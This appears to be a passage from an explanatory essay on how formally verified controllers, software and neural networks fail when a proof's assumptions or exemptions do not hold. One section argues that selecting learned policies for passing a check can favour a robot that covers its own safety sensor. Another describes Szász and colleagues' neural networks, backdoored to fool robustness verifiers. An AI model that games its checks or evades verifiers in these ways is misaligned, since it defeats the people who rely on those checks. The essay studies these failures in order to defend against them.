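The system can win this game only by making an assumption false. The method resembles a vacuity check. If the system can win, the tool can also look for a small set of assumptions that causes the problem.

The warehouse specification fails the test. When someone steps within 2.85 m of a robot whose sensor is against a wall, the environment has not yet violated any assumption, but it will 0.1 s later, whatever anyone does.

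*Spectra* (2019), which describes a specification language and its tools, cites an earlier study that found the problem to be common. The language's tools can show the engineer a strategy that forces the environment to break the assumptions made about it, which is easier to understand than a bare warning.

### A delivery robot that stops trying

Conner and colleagues showed in experiments how a reasonable assumption can create this gap. They synthesized supervisors, programs that choose a robot's next action. In one simulated task, a robot has to fetch items and deliver them to a table, but any movement can fail. If movements could fail forever, no controller could guarantee delivery, so the specification has to include an assumption about when movements succeed.

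The first version assumed that the statement "if the robot attempts a move, the move succeeds" would hold again and again. This assumption was too weak, and slugs found no controller. After each failure, the robot had to spend a step logging it. The robot attempted no move in that step, so the statement held automatically. The environment could therefore make every move fail without breaking the assumption.

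The natural repair is a flag that goes up when the robot attempts a move and comes down only when a move succeeds. The new assumption says that, again and again, either the flag is down or a move succeeds. With this version slugs did find a controller. But if the robot stops attempting moves after one failure, no move can succeed and the flag stays up forever. The assumption is then false, and the specification no longer requires a delivery.

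Conner and colleagues ran 44 trials of this version, covering two ways of encoding the actions and 22 orders of listing the variables. Every resulting controller contained a trap, a group of states that the robot can enter but from which it can never complete the delivery. In one trap, the robot repeatedly tries to put an item down and never drives anywhere again.

They also tried adding a guarantee that the robot must keep retrying while the flag is up. Slugs returned the same controller with the same trap, because once the assumption is false, the system no longer has to meet any of its recurring guarantees, including the new one.

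The approach worked better without any assumption that moves eventually succeed. The guarantee then is that, again and again, the robot either finishes or sees an action fail. If only finitely many actions fail, the robot must finish. If actions keep failing forever, it need not deliver anything. This guarantee is weaker than the designers wanted, but anyone who reads it can see the weakness. None of the controllers built this way had a trap.

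A specification that fails the well-separation test doesn't always produce a bad controller. Specifications for a coffee machine and a river-crossing puzzle failed with the same kind of flag, but their controllers had no traps. The test can also flag something that the system's own rules prevent. In the delivery task, it flagged an assumption that the robot never carries two items, because the test ignores the rule that forbids the robot from picking up a second one. Rewording the assumption to describe the next step rather than the current one removed this warning from all seven specifications that Conner and colleagues checked, and slugs produced the same controllers as before.

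They therefore also search the finished controller's states for traps. This search found every trap in the delivery trials, although proposition counts, memory use and synthesis time had given no specific sign of them. However, a controller can pass the search even if it could circle forever past an exit without taking it.

### Asking for more than the conditional

A designer can also change what the tool counts as a good result. Bloem and colleagues score the possible outcomes under several approaches, three of which appear below. Only the order of the scores within a column matters.

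| Outcome | Plain conditional | Error-resilient synthesis | Cooperative synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption true, guarantee kept | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumption false, guarantee kept | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumption true, guarantee broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumption false, guarantee broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the plain conditional, a robot that covers its sensor and hits someone gets the same score as one that delivers its load safely. Under the cooperative scoring, covering the sensor and hitting someone is the worst possible outcome.

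Error-resilient synthesis deals with assumptions that fail for any reason. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes at once. If a 100th plane arrives, a controller built from the plain conditional may serve none of them. One remedy is to require the controller to keep its guarantees through up to k violations, as long as it then has enough time to recover. Another is to warn a human operator before the controller reaches a state in which it could fail. Neither requires the controller to avoid causing the violation. Bloem and colleagues conclude that every approach they reviewed fails to fully meet at least one of their goals. They want a controller to be correct, do as well as possible when assumptions fail, keep trying in apparently hopeless situations, and help the environment satisfy the assumptions.

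Majumdar and colleagues address the last of these goals by requiring that the controller always leave the environment some way to continue that satisfies its recurring assumptions. They call such a controller non-conflicting. In the maze, this requirement prevents the robot from parking in the lower left cell forever, and their algorithm instead produces a controller that makes the robot wait its turn. The algorithm's worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of states, as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

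An engineer can't get the same effect by adding another GR(1) guarantee, because a guarantee describes what happens in each run, whereas this requirement also depends on what could have happened instead. A recording of a robot sitting in the passage doesn't show whether it would have moved if the other robot had behaved differently. The requirement covers only recurring assumptions, so a designer would have to protect the sensor's 0.1 s limit, which is a safety property, in some other way.

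### What counts as an assumption about the environment

A system can't meet its specification by breaking an assumption if it can't affect whether the assumption holds. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) start from a specification that no system can meet and compute an assumption that makes it achievable. The assumption must restrict only the environment, meaning that the environment can satisfy it whatever the system does. It should also be as weak as possible.

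"As weak as possible" turns out to be hard to define. In one of their examples, a system must eventually grant every request, but may not grant anything in the step after a "cancel" signal or another grant. The environment can block every grant by sending "cancel" forever. The engineer could assume that:

- "Cancel" never occurs. This works, but the resulting system would simply ignore the signal.
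- "Cancel" is off infinitely often. This restricts the environment even when nobody has made a request.
- After each request, "cancel" is eventually off. This sounds right but isn't enough, because "eventually" includes the step in which the request arrives.
- After each request, "cancel" is off at some later step. This is enough.

Infinitely many sufficient assumptions lie between the last two, and for some specifications no single one is the weakest. The algorithm first removes as few of the environment's possible moves as it can. It then selects some of the remaining moves and requires the environment to make each one infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances to. Finding the smallest set of such moves is NP-hard, so Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann accept any set from which no move can be dropped.

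An assumption computed this way describes the environment the controller needs, which may differ from the real one. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) describes methods that repeatedly find a way for the environment to defeat every controller, then add an assumption that rules it out. This automates the habit of answering each counterexample with a new assumption, so it carries the same risk of over-constraining the environment. Engineers can also make this mistake by hand. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a specification which assumed that turning would clear the robot's distance sensor. The developers inspected the synthesized controller and found nothing wrong, but in a real room the forklift turned in a corner, faced another wall and stopped.

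Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2019), in *Planning under LTL Environment Specifications*, treat an assumption as a description of the environment's strategies, which are rules for responding to whatever the agent does. An assumption is legitimate only if at least one environment strategy makes it true against every possible agent. "The robot eventually presses the door button" fails this test because the robot may never press it. The test matters because, as *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) explains, an agent that falsifies its assumption no longer has a valid model of the world and may not have reached its goal either.

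Planning under such an assumption A means reaching the goal G in every environment that guarantees A whatever the agent does. Synthesis for "if A, then G" is more demanding, because the controller must also succeed in environments that only happen to satisfy A with that particular controller. For example, people might keep below 1.5 m/s around a quiet robot but run from a noisy one. They don't guarantee the speed limit, but a quiet controller synthesized for the conditional must still be safe around them. Aminof and colleagues prove that whenever one problem has a solution, so does the other. A tool can therefore solve the planning problem by synthesizing for the conditional. If the real environment guarantees A, the resulting controller can't satisfy the conditional by making A false, so it must achieve G.

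The sensor assumption passes this first test trivially, because an environment can guarantee it by never sending anyone near the robot. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis*. They call a specification proper if it allows at least one run and every run it allows could come from an environment that guarantees the specification against every agent.

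In an ordinary run, someone approaches a robot next to a wall and the sensor reports them in time. If the robot could have covered its sensor within that 0.1 s, the assumption held only because the robot didn't. An environment that guarantees the assumption whatever the robot does couldn't have allowed the approach, so the assumption isn't proper. Every specification has a largest part that meets this stricter standard, which the paper calls the specification's core. Here, the core allows people to approach only when the robot cannot cover its sensor in time. Computing the core would show an engineer that the assumption implicitly keeps people away from robots near walls.

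Aminof and colleagues give algorithms for checking whether a specification is proper and for computing its core. But two proper specifications can combine into one that isn't, so engineers would have to check their assumptions together.

A simpler repair for the warehouse is to separate what the sensor does from what the robot does. The engineer could assume that the sensor reports people within 0.1 s whenever nothing covers it, and add a guarantee that the robot never covers it. A robot that presses the sensor against a wall would then violate this guarantee, while the assumption would remain true.

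### From synthesized controllers to learned policies

The theorems establish that a controller can meet a specification by breaking its assumptions, and the maze and delivery experiments show that slugs, a synthesis tool, returns such controllers. Neither result shows whether training would produce a policy that does this. Slugs searches the whole model and does not rank the controllers that meet the specification. For one coffee-machine specification, the order of the variables in the file determined which of two valid controllers it returned. A learned policy instead depends on what it encounters in training and on which behaviour is rewarded.

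There is still reason to expect that selecting a policy for passing a check makes this kind of gap more likely to matter. Suppose that, of 1,000 candidate policies, 10 pass by avoiding people, 5 pass by covering the sensor, and the rest fail. A policy chosen at random has a 0.5% chance of covering the sensor. That chance rises to about 4% if passing makes a policy ten times as likely to be chosen, and to 33% if the developer accepts only policies that pass. If the task is so hard that only one policy passes by avoiding people, while five still pass by covering the sensor, a developer who accepts only passing policies has an 83% chance of choosing one that covers the sensor.

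In this example, stronger selection increases the risk only up to a limit, which depends on how many policies pass in each way. Other pressures can raise the risk further. A robot that never brakes for people may deliver faster, so a reward for speed would favour covering the sensor.

A developer could also create the gap by choosing which test data to use. Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 simulated trips and discards those in which the sensor failed, because the safety claim doesn't cover them. If a policy has 100 collisions but covers its sensor just before 90 of them, the evaluator would count only 10. The evaluator could detect this by also counting collisions in the discarded trips and checking whether the robot's own movements caused the sensor to fail.

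## Verified software that failed in the parts left out of the proof

A program can also fail in ordinary use when its proof is correct and nothing exploits the assumptions, because engineers rarely verify everything. They may leave a module unverified, exclude some inputs, or tell the verification tool to accept an unproved lemma. Such exemptions are hard to avoid because proofs take so much work. *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2023) reports that the developers of seL4, an operating system kernel, spent two person-months translating their prototype into C and about 20 person-years on the proof.

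### Code that connects a verified program to the world

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers, which exchange messages to stay consistent. The developers had proved that the code follows its protocol, the rules by which the servers coordinate. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools.

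Chapar's developers had proved causal consistency, which means nobody sees the effect of a change without its cause. Suppose one user posts a question and another replies. A third user who can see the reply should also see the question. But Chapar's servers sent updates over UDP, a network protocol that can lose a message or deliver it twice. If an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and could overwrite the question while the reply stayed visible. The theorem was true, but it assumed a reliable network. The developers correctly responded that causal consistency holds if the network has the properties in their model, but that doesn't help anyone who runs the system over UDP.

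Verdi's proof didn't cover the code that saves data to disk and recovers it after a crash. Every 1,000 events, the server saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk. A crash in between lost the data.

Another Verdi crash happened in code generated from the verified program. When a server came back after missing more than 500,000 requests, another server called a function to list the missing entries. The function ran out of stack memory, which a program uses to track unfinished function calls. The proof covered what the function returns, but not how much memory it needs.

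Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs could make servers crash or hang. The developers of Verdi and Chapar had set out to prove only safety properties, which a crashed server can satisfy. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

A case from 2026 follows the same pattern. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Lean (2026), the project behind the language, summarises the result by writing that the AI "proved the code correct". One of the main theorems is that

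decompress(compress(data)) = data

for any data smaller than one gigabyte. (A later version replaces this fixed limit with one that the user chooses.) On its own, the theorem would also hold for a library that left the data uncompressed. It covers only data that the library itself has compressed, so it does not cover a file from an attacker.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when its author had an AI agent attack the library. The author removed the theorems and documentation first, so that the agent wouldn't know that the code was verified. In about 19 hours the agent ran the program on more than 105 million generated inputs, and it found no memory errors in the verified code. But it did find two bugs elsewhere:

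- **The archive reader.** An archive of 156 bytes can declare that it contains several exabytes of data. The library believed the declared size, asked for that much memory and crashed. This module had no theorems at all.
- **Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.** To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. It calculated this sum in 64 bits, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the result wrapped around to 23, like the packet counter that jumped from 0 to 15. The program could then write far past the end of a 23-byte space.

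Neither bug makes the theorem about compression false. The theorem doesn't cover the archive reader, and it describes a mathematical function, which never runs out of memory or writes to the wrong address. But the runtime bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, so other verified programs could have it too.

### Wrong specifications and unchecked proofs

When a specification is too weak, the theorem is true but guarantees less than readers expect. IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. If a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, gets no reply and sends the request again, the counter should go up by 1, not 2. IronFleet's code handled this correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable that handling, the proof still passed. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider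 it a bug, and they added a comment explaining it to the source code.

Chapar's specification bug was a vacuous check. A test program for photo uploads was supposed to check that once a post appears, its photo does too. The program checked the post instead of the photo, inside a branch that runs only when the post has appeared, so the check could never fail.

Tool bugs are more serious because they can make the tool accept a false theorem. IronFleet's build program ran the prover but stopped reading its output before the line reporting a crash, so it treated the crash as a success. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet crashed because its libraries were incompatible, so the build program could accept any program, even one that asserted *false*. The part of the tool that reasons about proofs worked correctly. Proof checkers can have bugs too. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard,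 August 2026) showed that a malicious program could make Lean's kernel accept a proof that 0 = 1.

A dispute about cryptographic software concerns proofs that the verification tool never checked. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs.

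Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the first version of Kobeissi's paper in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He acknowledged bugs in unverified parts of libcrux, including one he had introduced himself, but wrote that nobody had yet found any in the verified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, answered the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which describes two wrong specifications and one false lemma.

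One of the wrong specifications concerns ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM saves space by storing numbers from 0 to 3,328 in only d bits. To recover a number from its stored value y, the standard calculates 3329·y/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. In whole-number arithmetic, a program can round by adding half the divisor before it divides:

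⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. That constant is half of 3,329 and belongs in the formula for compression, which divides by 3,329. With d = 4, a stored 0 should give 0, but the specification gives ⌊1664/16⌋ = 104.

The library's actual code used the right formula, so a proof that the code matched the specification should have failed. But the build system was set to accept that proof without checking it. The false lemma, that numbers up to 4,095 all fit in a single bit, went undetected for a similar reason. The build system skipped slow proofs unless someone changed a setting, and Symbolic Software found no automated script that changed it. A status page listed the module as fully verified, while a comment at the top of the file described its verification as "Lax".

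This conflicts with Bhargavan's statement that every change to the code must pass verification again before the team accepts it. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Bhargavan wrote the faulty specification, and Symbolic Software sells security audits and later released a competitor to hpke-rs. But anyone can check the arithmetic, which confirms the error, although Symbolic Software overstates its extent. The company claims that the specification is wrong on every input for five values of d. That is true for four of them, but for d = 11 the specification is wrong on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

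Because of the three mistakes, the claimed proof gave no evidence that the code was correct, though none of them made the running code wrong. In *Verification Facade*, a separate 2026 paper, Kobeissi argues that the tool translating libcrux's code for the prover can also distort behaviour that matters for security.

### Using tests to find gaps in a specification

IronFleet's seven-line change suggests a way to find gaps before they cause failures. Ji automated this with a tool called Fast, which injects faults into a program much as *MutDafny* does. Fast also runs the project's ordinary tests to help separate real gaps from false alarms. If a changed program passes the proof but fails a test, the specification omits something the project's testers wanted.

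Ji tried this on the Diem Payment Network, a payment system with about 2,000 lines of core code and an unusually extensive specification. Fast found 404 places to change the code, and 16 of the changed programs still passed the proof. Thirteen of these revealed cases that the specification had omitted and now covers, and the other three were harmless.

One omission concerned replay attacks, in which someone submits a copy of an old payment to make it happen again. To prevent this, the program adds 1 to an account's sequence number after each transaction. Fast changed the 1 to 0, and the proof still passed, although a unit test caught the change.

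Amazon's s2n, which implements the encryption protocol behind secure websites, was too large for Fast to try every combination of changes, so Fast favoured changes that brought the program closer to passing the proof. In 72 hours it found 348 changed programs that passed. Ji examined 22 of them, giving priority to those that failed a test, and found 21 gaps in the specification. Because Ji chose the programs this way, the sample can't be used to estimate what share of all 348 would reveal a gap.

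In both projects, the original code did what its developers wanted, so the gaps Ji found are places where a future mistake could pass the proof. The method also depends on good tests. For six of the 21 gaps in s2n, no test reached the changed code, so someone had to judge those cases by hand.

### Neural networks and exact arithmetic

A safety proof for a neural network can leave out the computer's arithmetic. A common property to verify is robustness, which means that small changes to an input, such as slightly altering the pixels of a photograph, don't change the network's answer. Verifiers usually prove this for a mathematical model of the network that calculates with exact real numbers. But computers round their results, because they use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits.

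Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can make a robustness claim false. They took a trained network and searched for inputs that broke a verifier's claims about it. They also built networks that made another type of verifier give wrong results. They concluded that a verifier must account for rounding accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in the verifier's own calculations.

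Careful verifiers now allow for their own rounding errors, but that solves only part of the problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as a particular computer runs it. Let f(x) measure how far the correct answer is ahead of the others for input x, and let D be the set of inputs to check. A theoretically sound verifier proves that

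f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in D.

What users need is that

z ≥ 0 for every x in D and every z in r(x, E),

where r(x, E) is the set of results that the network can produce in the deployment environment E. This is nondeterminism again. The set can contain several results because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order each time, and in floating-point arithmetic the order matters.

In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1. But the common 32-bit floating-point format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1, so a computer that uses it can get 0. With 64-bit numbers it gets 1. The order of operations can also change the result. In 64 bits, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. An attacker can build such a sum into a network and use the result as a switch. The switch stays at 1 in exact arithmetic, and the network behaves well, but on the target computer it becomes 0 and the network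 gives the wrong answer for most inputs.

Szász and colleagues built networks with backdoors of this kind, which detect the precision or order of the computer's operations. These networks could mislead every verifier they tested. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because it would still check the network as it behaves without rounding error. They argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit, as one alternative.

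In these attacks, the theorem about f is true, but the deployed network computes a different function. Because the researchers designed the networks to fool verifiers, the result shows what an attacker could do but doesn't measure how often ordinary certificates fail. However, they cite earlier work in which changing only the order of operations was enough to create inputs that a network gets wrong.

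### How well the verified parts held up

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs in the three verified research prototypes and found none in more than eight months. They also examined a year of bug reports from four widely used systems that nobody had formally verified. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and every system had at least one of these. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. But protocols are notoriously hard to implement, so it is impressive that the prototypes had no known protocol bugs.

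Random testing of compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions, gave a similar result. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years using a tool that generates random C programs. A tester can compile the same program with several compilers and compare how the results behave. The team reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed or silently produced wrong code.

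One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its output behaves as the source program requires. Fonseca and colleagues attribute 11 of the bugs to CompCert. The testers found bugs in its front end, which reads the source code and which the proof didn't cover. They found none in its verified optimisation stages, although every other compiler had bugs in its own optimisation stages. According to a passage from the paper quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), testing the 2011 development version for about six years of processor time revealed no wrong-code errors.

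Bhargavan reports a comparable record for HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in its specifications. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C code that accompany about 135,000 lines generated from verified code. This is a developer's account of his own project, but HACL* has had many outside reviewers.

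The US military research agency DARPA tested verified software against deliberate attack in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including an unmanned helicopter called Little Bird that ran seL4. In 2015, professional attackers spent six weeks trying to take control of the helicopter. They started with access to one part of its computer system and could not break into the rest. The engineers had also redesigned the software to separate critical parts from non-critical ones, so the proofs alone don't explain the result.

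Fonseca and colleagues explain that verified parts have few bugs because a bug survives there only if a programmer makes a mistake in the code and the specification or the tool has a matching fault that hides it. The libcrux case supports this explanation. Its specification was wrong and its code was right, so running the full check would have exposed the disagreement.

### Which exemptions were on record

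seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof assumes to be correct, including about 340 lines of assembly code in the version for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the hardware. It also explains that the proof's treatment of virtual memory, which keeps programs out of one another's data, partly depends on human judgement.

One of the listed assumptions is known to be false. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape, but the developers state that the model omits some. For example, the proof doesn't cover timing channels, where an attacker might learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

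In the other cases, the exemptions were often harder to find:

| System | What the proof left out | What was on record beforehand | Was the theorem false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Timing channels | The developers list them | No |
| Chapar | Lost and repeated messages | The formal model assumes a reliable network, but the servers used UDP | No |
| IronFleet | Requests that take effect twice | The developers knew, but explained it in the code only after the bug report | No, but it was weaker than users might expect |
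| libcrux | Proofs that the tool skipped | The build settings showed it, but the status page said "yes" | Yes, in the case of the 12-bit lemma |
| lean-zip | The archive reader | The module had no theorems, but the summary didn't mention this | No |
| Verdi | Limits on stack memory | The assumption was implicit, and a crash revealed it | No |

Most of these exemptions were visible before anything failed, but often only in the source code or build settings. Documentation can also be wrong, as it was for libcrux. Kobeissi compared Cryspen's libraries with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The developers differed in how systematically they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether they ran the proofs automatically.

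A record is most useful when it states a testable condition. "We trust the runtime" is too vague to test, but an engineer can test "the network never delivers a message twice". Fonseca and colleagues built tests for such conditions and for the specifications and tools, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. seL4's list is similarly specific about devices that can write to memory without going through the processor. For the proof to apply, users must either leave such devices out or verify the software that controls them.

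## Models of the physical world and monitoring them in operation

An engineer can check seL4's condition about devices once, before switching the machine on. Assumptions about moving things are harder to check in advance, since people may walk slowly all morning and run in the afternoon. The engineer has to describe the motion correctly and also detect when it departs from that description.

A hybrid model describes such a system by combining a program with differential equations. The program represents the controller, which makes decisions at separate moments. The equations describe what happens in between, such as how a robot's position changes with its speed. In the notation of KeYmaera, the prover behind the robot theorem,

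x′ = v & H

means that x changes at the rate v while the condition H is true. The equations may stop at any moment, and they must stop before H becomes false. The program then takes its next step, and the cycle repeats. Engineers use H for physical facts, such as that a ball can't fall through the floor. But H is also an environment assumption, and a reader can easily overlook it among the equations.

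### A ball that waits for the paddle

André Platzer (2013), in *Lecture Notes on Events & Delays*, shows students how H can go wrong. A ball bounces straight up and down, with height h and velocity v, and must never rise above 5. A paddle can hit it back down when it is between 4 and 5. The first model has the equations

h′ = v, v′ = −g & h ≥ 0,

and a program that reverses the ball at the floor and at the paddle. The proof fails, because the equations can carry the ball from 3 to 6 without giving the program a turn. To make sure that the paddle gets its chance, a student might add an upper limit:

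h′ = v, v′ = −g & 0 ≤ h ≤ 5.

The equations now have to stop at height 5 at the latest, and the proof succeeds. But it would also succeed without the paddle, because the equations never take the ball above 5 and the program changes only the ball's velocity. In this model, a rising ball that reaches 5 hangs in the air until the controller acts, whereas a real ball would keep rising.

The safety property is an environment guarantee, so an engineer could expose the mistake by replacing the controller with an arbitrary one. *Recitation 5*, an exercise sheet by Mitsch for the same course, gives a starker example. A point must not pass a maximum position, but its controller always sets its speed to 1,000. The proof still succeeds because the equations apply only up to the maximum.

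Platzer's repair adds a second set of equations for heights of 5 and above. The two regions share the height 5, so the ball can pass from one to the other, but only after the program runs. This version exposes a real fault in the controller, which can hit the ball twice in a row at height 5. Each hit reverses the ball's direction, so the second sends it up again. Once the controller hits only rising balls, the proof succeeds, and this time it depends on the paddle.

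### Adding a reaction time

The repaired model still assumes that the controller acts at the exact moment the ball reaches 5, but a real computer checks the height only at intervals. Platzer therefore adds a clock t, resets it after each control step, and replaces the height limit with t ≤ 1. The controller now runs at least once a second, wherever the ball is.

With g = 1, a ball at height 3 rising at 3.5 will be at height 3 + 3.5 − 0.5 = 6 one second later. If the controller checks only at those two moments, it misses the ball's passage between 4 and 5. The proof therefore fails, and the engineer can find the reason in the failed attempt.

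The controller has to look ahead. After one second the ball will be at h + v − ½, so the controller could hit it whenever h > 5½ − v. This rule misses some slow balls. A ball at 4.9 rising at 0.5 will be back at 4.9 one second later, so the controller doesn't hit it, but halfway through that second it reaches 5.025. Platzer adds a rule for slow balls that checks the highest point they will reach, h + v²/2. The proof succeeds with both rules and one more correction, which makes the paddle rule run when the ball is on the floor.

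Even this model isn't realistic. The controller can now hit the ball at any height, although the paddle was supposed to reach only from 4 to 5. Platzer leaves fixing this as an exercise, along with explaining why a very fast ball doesn't disprove the theorem. The theorem still holds because the condition h ≥ 0 stops the equations at the instant the ball lands, so the controller can react to a bounce without delay. If the ball lands at a speed of 10, the floor sends it up, the paddle rule sends it down, and the floor sends it up again, all without time passing, so the ball in the model never leaves the floor. A real ball would pass height 5 about half a second after the bounce, possibly before the controller's next check.

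### Collision warnings for pilots

Hybrid models have also helped engineers find faults in ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to succeed TCAS. ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The advice comes from a large table that the system's designers computed in advance to balance the risk of a collision against needless alarms.

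Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proved conditions under which an advisory prevents a near collision, which they define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They then compared the table with those conditions. The proofs and the comparison rely on several assumptions:

- The other aircraft, called the intruder, climbs or descends at a constant rate, and both aircraft fly straight when seen from above.
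- The pilot starts to comply within a set time, normally 5 seconds for an ordinary advisory and 3 for a strengthened one.
- The pilot then accelerates at no less than a set rate, normally a quarter of gravity for an ordinary advisory.
- Until then, the pilot may manoeuvre vertically in any way, up to a maximum acceleration.
- The system knows the position and speed of both aircraft exactly.

The delay makes a large difference. Suppose two aircraft are in level flight at the same height and closing at 800 feet per second, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. A pilot who reacts at once gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds, so the advisory must come when the aircraft are at least about 4,900 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds first, that distance rises to about 8,900 feet.

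The first condition required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. In about 15 billion of the table's states, its advisory failed this condition although another would have met it. Many of these states were harmless, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice later. But some of the advice seemed to cause a near collision. In one case, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 600 feet higher, 4,000 feet away and descending. If neither changes course, the climbing aircraft passes safely above the intruder. The table advises the pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off and gets no further advice, the intruder descends into the pilot's aircraft. The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulation and was correcting it.

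Jeannin and colleagues then proved a second condition, which allows for one later correction, and checked it on all 648 billion states in the table. They found between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the delay and acceleration they assumed for the pilot. These counts don't measure how often ACAS X would fail in flight, because the states are points on a grid, not a sample of real encounters, and the conditions are conservative enough to reject some safe advice. The check also left out the values that ACAS X calculates between the table's points.

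Some of the assumptions are known to fail. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after conflicting advice from TCAS and air traffic control. A proof that assumes the pilot follows every advisory doesn't cover such a case. Intruders can also turn. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) therefore models the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions, and proves conditions under which the pilot always has a safe response. The proof still has to limit how sharply each aircraft can manoeuvre, because no strategy is guaranteed to escape a much more agile intruder. These limits serve the same purpose as the top speed V in the robot theorem.

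### Verifying a neural network without the aircraft

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and it gives advice about turning left or right. Researchers compressed the lookup table of an early prototype into 45 small neural networks, which became a popular test case for verification tools. Most of this verification is open-loop, meaning it examines a single output of a network. A typical property is that if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn. This property can be true even if the turn comes too late or the next command reverses it.

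A closed-loop analysis also includes the aircraft's motion and the networks' later commands. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) carried out such an analysis under the favourable assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each command exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

Bak and Tran's method rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, then works backwards from every possible near collision to check whether the aircraft could have reached it from out of range of each other. Within about a minute, it found cases that were also unsafe when the researchers replayed them without rounding. In one, the aircraft is already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turn it back into that path.

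These encounters would still be unsafe in a model that also allowed sensor errors and turning intruders, so the ideal assumptions, which usually weaken a safety result, make this one stronger.

Bak and Tran could prove safety against intruders at any speed in the networks' range only when the unmanned aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, although the networks are meant to work from 100 feet per second upwards. They also proved it for one fixed pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the unmanned aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Both proofs cover the version with rounded inputs, with checks for near collisions once a second. With the original networks, they found an unsafe encounter in which the unmanned aircraft flew at 964 feet per second. Random testing would probably have missed it. They found an average of 0.07 near collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters between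 aircraft at different heights, and none of the near collisions in 150 million encounters involved an unmanned aircraft faster than 343 feet per second.

### Deriving a monitor from the model

Sensors can detect when an intruder aircraft turns or a pilot ignores an advisory. A runtime monitor uses such measurements to check whether a proof's assumptions still hold. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how a theorem prover can derive the monitor from the verified model, so engineers don't have to guess what to check.

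Their example is a water tank with capacity m and current level x. At least once every ε seconds, a controller chooses the flow f into the tank, where a negative number means that water flows out. It may choose any flow with

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,

which can't overfill the tank before the next decision. The obvious thing to monitor is the safety property, x ≤ m. But this monitor raises the alarm only after the tank has overflowed. ModelPlex instead compares two successive readings and checks whether any run of the model leads from the first to the second. If x⁺ is the second reading and t the time between them, the check for the tank is

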